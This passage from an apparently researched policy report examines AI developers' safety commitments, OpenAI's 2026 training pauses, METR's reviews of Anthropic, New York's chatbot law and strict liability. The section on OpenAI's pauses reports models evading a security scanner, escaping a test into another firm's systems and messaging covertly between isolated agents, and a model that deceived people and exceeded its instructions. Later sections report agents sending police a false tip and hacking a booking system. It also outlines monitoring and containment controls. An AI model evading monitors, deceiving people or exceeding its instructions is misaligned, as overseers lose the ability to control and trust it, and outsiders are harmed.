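In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation as reasons for the change, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, saw no sense in pausing alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The newsletter also noted that Anthropic had just raised $30 billion.

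A company that falls behind loses customers and influence over safety at the same time, so the public evidence can't show which loss worried Anthropic more. The Pentagon's ultimatum also came on 24 February, but it is unlikely to have caused the revision. It concerned Anthropic's usage rules, which this policy doesn't cover, and a document this long must have taken more than a day to write.

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and now expected it to make some effort on safety as long as this did not interfere much with its business plans. Strictly speaking, Anthropic revised its commitment openly, but the critics have a good point, since a promise to stop later is worth little if the company can withdraw it before then. Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared, in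 which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before ever having to keep it.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI addresses the same problem in its *Preparedness Framework*, which it revised in April 2025. Under the framework's basic rules, OpenAI will not release a model with a High level of dangerous capability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

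The April revision added an exception: if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

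These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's new policy, and OpenAI's basic rules remain in force until it announces an exception. OpenAI's written rule about stopping has therefore been the stricter of the two since February 2026. But OpenAI's leaders decide whether the conditions apply. They can reject the recommendations of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI has not announced any use of the exception.

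Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Between October 2024 and April 2025, three companies with very different customers each made some protections depend on what rivals did. Racing explains this better than differences in their customers do, as the economic models predicted. The evidence is mixed on whether companies weaken their rules when they fall behind. Anthropic was far behind OpenAI in sales when it added its footnote in 2024, but it was catching up quickly when it dropped the promise to pause.

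The argument that a developer adds little risk because others are careless works better for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants to build a weapon and can already use one unprotected model gains little from a second. But a model that escapes its developer's control is a separate danger at each company. If one careless developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this way in a year, two equally careless developers have a combined chance of

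1 − 0.98² = 3.96%,

or almost double. A rival's carelessness may justify weaker safeguards against misuse, but it gives a company no reason to guard its own models less carefully. Neither company's rule for exceptions makes this distinction clearly.

In May, OpenAI (2026) also introduced a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California's law and European rules. According to that document, the Preparedness Framework will continue to cover practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic likewise covers its legal duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Keeping the documents separate is reasonable because a statute may define catastrophe differently from a company's scientists, but it may also make the voluntary promises, including those about delay, harder for a regulator to enforce.

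### OpenAI pauses training

OpenAI's restraint in 2026 followed several incidents with its own models.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped staff from using a new model | The model deliberately worked around a security scanner |
| July | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems |
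| Announced 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold | The July break-in, and early signs that Astra had Critical hacking abilities |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached an outside chatbot |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | The model deceived people and went beyond its instructions |

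According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the July models reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software components. They also wrote files to the service to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, so no rule about releases would have prevented it.

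In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A fixed number of machines can then do only

100 ÷ 120 = 83%

of the work they did before. For a company short of computing power, this is a substantial and continuing expense, and arguably a bigger sacrifice than the two-week pause.

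The September incident was much smaller. An agent working on a search exercise found a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run did not stop for two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said staff should pause a run if they couldn't rule out a serious security violation within 30 minutes. OpenAI met its target for detecting the problem but apparently missed its target for stopping it, unless the alert fell into a lower category.

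Customer choice does little to explain these costly pauses. Any company whose model broke into another firm's computers would face legal risk and bad publicity, so OpenAI had strong reasons to react in August even if it cared only about profit. The September pause is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI stopped its most valuable research for 11 days over an incident with no reported damage. It also chose to publish the details.

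The pauses mainly affected research. OpenAI's accounts describe stopping training runs, evaluations and internal use, and do not mention cutting off models customers were already paying for. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses. Paying customers did suddenly lose access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a leading model, in June, after the US export-control order.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

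OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved the model because it showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked without checking with them first, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

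OpenAI's main framework is based on what models can do, but Jain objected to how this model behaved. The company therefore seems to have gone beyond the clearest requirements of its published rules.

Business customers may have made the decision easier. A company that lets an agent work on its software or its accounts has good reason to fear one that exceeds its instructions and then lies about it. A reliable model is worth more to such a buyer than a slightly cleverer one, so in this case safety also helps enterprise sales. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Withholding one version for several weeks costs a company far less than stopping the development of stronger models.

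### OpenAI's new review rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment because it doesn't yet trust training to prevent harm. It keeps frontier training off the internet, isolates each job in several layers, and has its strongest models try to break out. A central "Control Room" can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would help in an emergency, but not if staff take hours to give the order, as may have happened in September.

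The second stage carries some risk because a model that employees use for ordinary work can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore first tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and whether people can follow its reasoning well enough to notice. It then monitors all internal use. OpenAI also has outside organisations test its most capable models before release.

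These rules would have applied to the July research model, which makes them an improvement on rules that start with a product launch, but they are unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power companies use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to formalize the practices. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its rules. One of the most important things to check will be whether that version keeps the exception for careless rivals.

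### METR checks Anthropic's risk assessment

Anthropic now makes its decisions mostly through its own Risk Reports, so their accuracy matters a great deal. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the August report twice.

The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because of examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, they also thought its monitoring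 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This agreement is less reassuring than it first appears. If models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, each stronger model weakens the case that they are safe, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop before training one.

Anthropic provided extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This disagreement supports Anthropic's complaint in February that thresholds were ambiguous. It also shows why a company with billions of dollars at stake shouldn't be the only judge of an ambiguous threshold.

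Anthropic could have vetoed the first review but removed nothing from it. It has since accepted a stronger arrangement. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October the company gave six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk team and had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the industry to be one. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers with relatives, partners or housemates at the company, but not those with friends there.

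METR's published criticism suggests these ties have not silenced it. Gyges's other objection is harder to answer. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and METR has no power to stop a model, whereas a bank supervisor has legal authority.

### Investors and corporate structure

Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted unusual legal structures to protect their missions from investors. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares them with Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a non-profit, then capped its investors' profits, and is now a public benefit corporation. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lévesque, a law professor, concludes that all three companies end up following the market and resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest".

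The exceptions concerning rivals support Lévesque's argument fairly well, because companies with three different structures adopted similar ones. Anthropic's trust also has less say over the company's promises than one might expect, since the board must consult it before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy but does not need its approval.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms when it faced a serious threat to its business, and OpenAI interrupted its most valuable research, so "any tensions" is too strong. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) likewise credits the company with bold stands at substantial cost, while calling its safety culture inadequate. A better-supported conclusion is that these structures allow individual sacrifices but have not preserved a standing promise to stop.

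The financial pressure is easy to see in Anthropic's accounts. Lévesque cites its amended filing, which shows an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Its commitments to buy computing power, at $895.4 billion, equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate:

$895.4 billion ÷ ($17.0 billion × 4) = 13.2.

Anthropic can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing quickly, and a pause would reduce its income much faster than its bills. Anthropic has warned investors about misaligned models, but it has not promised as clearly to accept slower growth to avoid that danger.

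The February revision came nine months before the stock-market listing, so the listing itself cannot explain it. Private fundraising is a more plausible influence, since investors who had just supplied $30 billion would be unlikely to welcome a promise to stop. But no public document shows that they asked Anthropic to remove the promise.

### Who would gain from a slowdown?

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators employee-like access, so that each company could trust the others to keep an agreement to slow down. Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed.

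Albergotti (2026) gave a more cynical reading in the Semafor article *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*. He suggested that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. Amodei's essay appeared weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares, and investors might well prefer a company that expects its rivals to stop outspending it. If all developers slowed down together, each could spend less on training without falling behind the others.

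Anthropic's finances make this explanation less convincing. Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel most of its main computing contracts, so a slowdown would save less money than it might seem, and slower progress could hurt the sales that have to pay for those contracts. Even if the proposal is self-interested, that doesn't make it wrong. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that care only about profit both do better by slowing down when the risk is high enough.

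OpenAI has made a similar proposal. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for developers to act together and for governments to change developers' incentives. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company then suggested a series of capability thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, and one measure of progress would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI said its own pauses had hurt it competitively, and argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind.

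Such thresholds would bind the most advanced developer first and give others time to catch up, so they are a poor way for a market leader to protect its position. The cost of monitoring and outside evaluation could still burden smaller companies more. The proposal's greater weakness is that OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be or what would count as passing it, so it can support the plan without knowing whether it would have to delay its next model.

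## New York's chatbot law and the case for strict liability

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because the promise was voluntary. A law stays in force whatever a company's rivals do, and it can make some customers much more expensive to serve than others. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed such a law on 28 October 2026. It limits what chatbots may do with teenagers and with anyone whose age the company has not checked. Campaigners and some politicians want to go further and make developers pay for the harm their models cause, even when nobody can prove the developers were careless.

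### What the New York law covers

New York State Senate bill S9051B, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to any generative AI system that people interact with in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It calls these systems "covered AI companions", but the definition seems wide enough to include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) cautions that no court or regulator has confirmed this reading.

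The law lists twelve unsafe features, which cover chatbots that:

- suggest that they are human, alive or capable of emotion, imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or deceive minors about being a machine
- offer personal opinions or emotional appeals, flatter the user, or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings
- use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before
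- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, or encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help
- produce sexually explicit material
- put engagement ahead of their own safety guardrails
- simulate companionship in other ways that the state's attorney general identifies in regulations.

A company may offer these features only if it does not know the user to be a minor and has used an acceptable method to establish that the user is an adult. Adults whose age the company hasn't checked therefore get the same protection as minors. Until the state sets its own rules on age checks, companies must use a reasonable method that is hard to get around. They must also offer a choice of methods, including one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They can accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an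 adult.

The law exempts customer-service chatbots if they cannot respond on other topics, as well as tools for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance". It also exempts systems that a business uses internally, whatever topics they discuss.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its text and *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). Bot Mutiny also cites a news report that gave the date as 1 June, and notes that the governor attached an approval memo. New York governors often use such memos to record changes that legislators have agreed to make later, so the date could still change.

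### What a violation could cost

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, the company's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law gives injured users no right to sue. It also doesn't specify whether violations are counted per user, per conversation or per answer.

Even if each user counts only once, the maximum penalty is enormous compared with what a free user brings in. At ChatGPT's recent advertising income of about $2.50 per user each year, it equals

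$25,000 ÷ $2.50 = 10,000 years

of income from that person. For a subscriber who pays $240 a year, it equals about 104 years.

The law's age checks also raise costs most, relative to income, for companies that offer free products to a mass audience. If a check cost 50 cents, it would use up 20% of a year's advertising income from a free user, but only 0.2% of a year's subscription.

### Three products under the law

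| Product | Exempt? | What the company must do in New York |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot open to teenagers | No, because it answers questions on any topic | Remove the twelve features for teenagers and for users it has not checked |
| Adults-only chatbot without age checks | No | Start checking ages, or remove the features for everyone |
| A company's internal assistant | Yes | Nothing |

ChatGPT is a general chatbot open to teenagers. OpenAI already has a teenage version of it and software that estimates age, so it has less to build than a company starting from nothing. It would still have to change the product, because the law appears to bar the personal opinions and partner-like replies that Common Sense Media's testers got from ChatGPT.

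It is unclear whether age prediction counts as an acceptable method of checking age. If it does, OpenAI would not break this rule by mistaking a teenager for an adult, because the law protects only users the company actually knows are minors and users whose age it has not checked. A company would then have more reason to adopt an approved method than to reduce its error rate. A court might decide differently about a user who tells ChatGPT that she is 13.

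The ban on using old information could also make teenagers less safe. In Common Sense Media's tests, users who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts could get around some of Claude's protections by opening a new chat. The obvious remedy is for the chatbot to remember the warning signs. For a minor in New York, that would mean using health information from a previous session, and the law makes no exception for safety. The attorney general could try to resolve this problem through regulations.

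**An adults-only chatbot without age checks.** Setting a minimum age in the terms of service does little to protect a company under this law, because it can't rely on users' own claims to be adults. Anthropic asks Claude users for proof of age only when it sees signs that they are minors. It could argue that the software it uses to spot those signs counts as an age check. If that argument failed, Anthropic would have to check the ages of its New York users or give them all a version of Claude that never flatters anyone or expresses an opinion. The age rule has cost Anthropic very little so far, but this law could make it considerably more expensive.

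The law exempts assistants that businesses provide for internal use, so an employer can give staff, including 17-year-olds, an assistant that flatters them and remembers what they said about their health last month. This exemption makes business customers cheaper to serve than the public. It mentions only business entities, whereas an earlier draft, New York State Assembly's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), also exempted government agencies. A public school's chatbot may therefore have to comply.

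The law also favours narrow products. A mathematics tutor might qualify as technical assistance, but only if it is "unable" to talk about anything else. An instruction to stay on topic may not be enough, because users can often get a general-purpose model to depart from its instructions.

Developers that sell through other companies seem to gain the most. The signed law applies to operators, meaning whoever provides the chatbot to users. The Assembly's draft had also listed chatbot developers as responsible parties, but the signed text omits them. If a tutoring company builds its product on Claude, the tutoring company would normally be the operator. It can ask Anthropic for a model that makes compliance easier, but a small firm has little power to insist. Laufer and colleagues warned that rules that bind only the downstream firm could reduce a developer's own safety work.

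No developer can easily comply with the ban on sycophancy, because all 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested tended to side with users. The ban's effect will depend largely on whether the attorney general pursues cases over isolated compliments or only over persistent flattery.

### California's law and the federal inquiries

California took a narrower approach in SB 243, passed in 2025. The law applies to companion chatbots and concentrates on procedures. Its main requirements are that operators have a protocol for conversations about suicide, refer users to crisis services, report each year how often they did so, and remind minors every three hours to take a break (Ambrose, 2026, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*).

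These duties are much cheaper to meet than New York's because a company can add a crisis referral without redesigning its chatbot's personality. They also do less to address dependence, which can develop without mention of suicide. California went further in September 2026 with a law that, according to Levy, requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits.

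With no chatbot law of this kind to enforce, the Federal Trade Commission relies mainly on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which lets it compare what a company told consumers with what the company did. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, among others, to explain how they protected children who used companion chatbots and how they made money from engagement. Anthropic, which had no companion product, did not receive an order.

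The commission's next inquiry included Anthropic despite the company's customer base. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An inquiry does not show that a company broke the law. Eight states went further and sued OpenAI that month, Levy reports, for allegedly hurting children and deceiving adults.

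Enforcing laws against deception discourages companies from breaking their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. A precise public commitment gives regulators something to check, so vague language about caring for users is legally safer. New York's law avoids this problem because it applies even to companies that have promised nothing.

### The dispute over age checks

Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies. She opposes both universal age checks and bans on use by minors. Checking everyone's age makes adults give up some privacy to use a lawful product, and some adults have no government ID. She also argues that bans would cut teenagers off from support at hours when nobody else is available, and that many teenagers would get around the bans. More than 122 million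 Americans live in areas with too few mental-health professionals, so losing that support could matter.

She proposes that phones and computers let parents mark a device as a child's. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for that setting, and adults would not have to prove anything. Parents could also decide how much flattery or companionship their children's chatbots offer.

EFF, a digital-rights group, raises a related concern about a federal bill that does not formally require age checks. A company whose duties depend on a user's age will want to know every user's age. New York's law explicitly creates this pressure to check ages. A company can avoid the checks by removing the features for everyone, but that would make most general chatbots much less useful.

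Child-safety advocates doubt that parents can manage the problem alone. Common Sense Media's *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* argues that technology is "more powerful and persuasive than the notion of personal responsibility", and that only binding rules will change a whole industry. The group's fact sheet supporting the New York bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), stresses that the bill would hold companies accountable. The missing alerts in the tests of ChatGPT for Teens support this position by showing that a system that relies on parents can fail even careful parents.

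ITIF's case against bans is stronger than its case against New York's law, which lets teenagers keep using chatbots. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) claimed in May that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools. Legislators later added the exemption for narrow research and technical tools. The prediction could still come true if companies decide a compliant version for teenagers is not worth building and exclude those in New York. ITIF's device signal would be a useful addition, but it would miss teenagers whose parents never set it.

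### How strict liability works

New York's law mainly protects people who use chatbots, but strict liability could also protect people who have never used one. In most American injury cases, the victim has to prove that the defendant was negligent, or failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who must pay for any injury the animal causes even after taking precautions. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris in unexpected directions however careful the crew is.

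A calculation shows why the rule matters. Suppose a model causes $100 million of harm to outsiders each year, and a $30 million precaution would halve it. Suppose also that victims can prove negligence in only one case in five, and that a developer that takes the precaution is no longer negligent.

| Rule | Developer pays without the precaution | Developer pays with it | Saving | Worth $30 million? |
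|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Negligence | $20 million | $0 | $20 million | No |
| Strict liability | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |

The precaution prevents $50 million of harm, so society is better off with it, but only strict liability makes the developer pay for it. If victims could always prove negligence, taking the precaution would save the developer $100 million, so the developer would also take it under a negligence rule.

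Even with better proof, negligence law would have another limit. Courts ask whether a driver was drunk or texting, but not whether choosing a heavy car was reasonable. LawAI, a legal research group, published a post predicting that courts will likewise ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all. In the example, $50 million of harm remains after the precaution, so strict liability would make the model unprofitable to release if it earned only $40 million a year. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* makes the same point about a railway whose trains start fires. If the railway must pay for the damage, it will keep running only if it creates more value than the fires destroy.

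The case for strict liability is strongest when AI harms people who are not the developer's customers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, the law professor Gabriel Weil is less concerned with how companies treat their customers than with harm to third parties. Kahn describes two minor cases involving government agencies that had not asked for help from an internal Anthropic agent. The agent tried to fill in US State Department visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

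The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would apply only to catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers would have to pay only if their general-purpose model was trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and was powerful enough to cause such a catastrophe. The computing threshold spares small companies, but it could miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

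Legislators would probably have to create a strict liability rule. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) cites the law professor Ryan Calo, who thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under existing law. Several US senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI and Anthropic supported opposing bills on who should pay for AI catastrophes. Both companies now earn most of their revenue from businesses, so their choice of customers does not easily explain the split.

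### Objections to strict liability

Kahn reports that strict liability might not work, could hold back open models, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

Strict liability may fail if a company cannot pay. Character.AI, which gave up its teenage users in 2025, had filed for bankruptcy by the time Kahn wrote in October 2026, and people who win damages against a bankrupt company may collect very little. Compulsory insurance could help, but Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that broad strict liability would duplicate cover that people already have. Companies would probably raise prices to cover the cost of their own insurance, and the public could lose overall if the gain in safety were small. This objection is weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, which would not cover everyday accidents.

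Strict liability is harder to apply to open models, because a developer that lets anyone download a model earns nothing from most of its users yet might have to pay for the harm they cause. Many developers would stop releasing their strongest models. That would reduce some dangers, but also take useful tools from researchers and small firms and leave more of the market to a few large companies. Bryan Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, replies that giving something away should not bring immunity, since ordinary injury law does not exempt charities. His argument is sound on fairness, but liability would still reduce the supply of open models.

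The effect on customers' markets comes from how developers sell access. Suppose a legal-advice firm earns $5 from a task and pays the developer $1 for the AI. If the expected harm from the task is $2 and the developer must pay for all of it, the developer loses $1. It could raise its fee to $3, which would still leave the firm with $2. But a developer often can't tell careful firms from careless ones, so it may have to charge them all the same fee. The developer could instead offer legal advice itself, control the safeguards and keep the whole $5.

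Strict liability would therefore reverse an incentive in New York's law, which lets a developer reduce its legal risk by leaving downstream firms to serve the public. A developer that served the public itself might prevent more accidents, but its former customers would have to compete with it. Legislators could soften this effect by dividing liability between the developer and the downstream firm according to what each controls. That division can be difficult. In an Australian case described by Axios, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The model's maker, the company that deployed the agent and the man could each blame the others.
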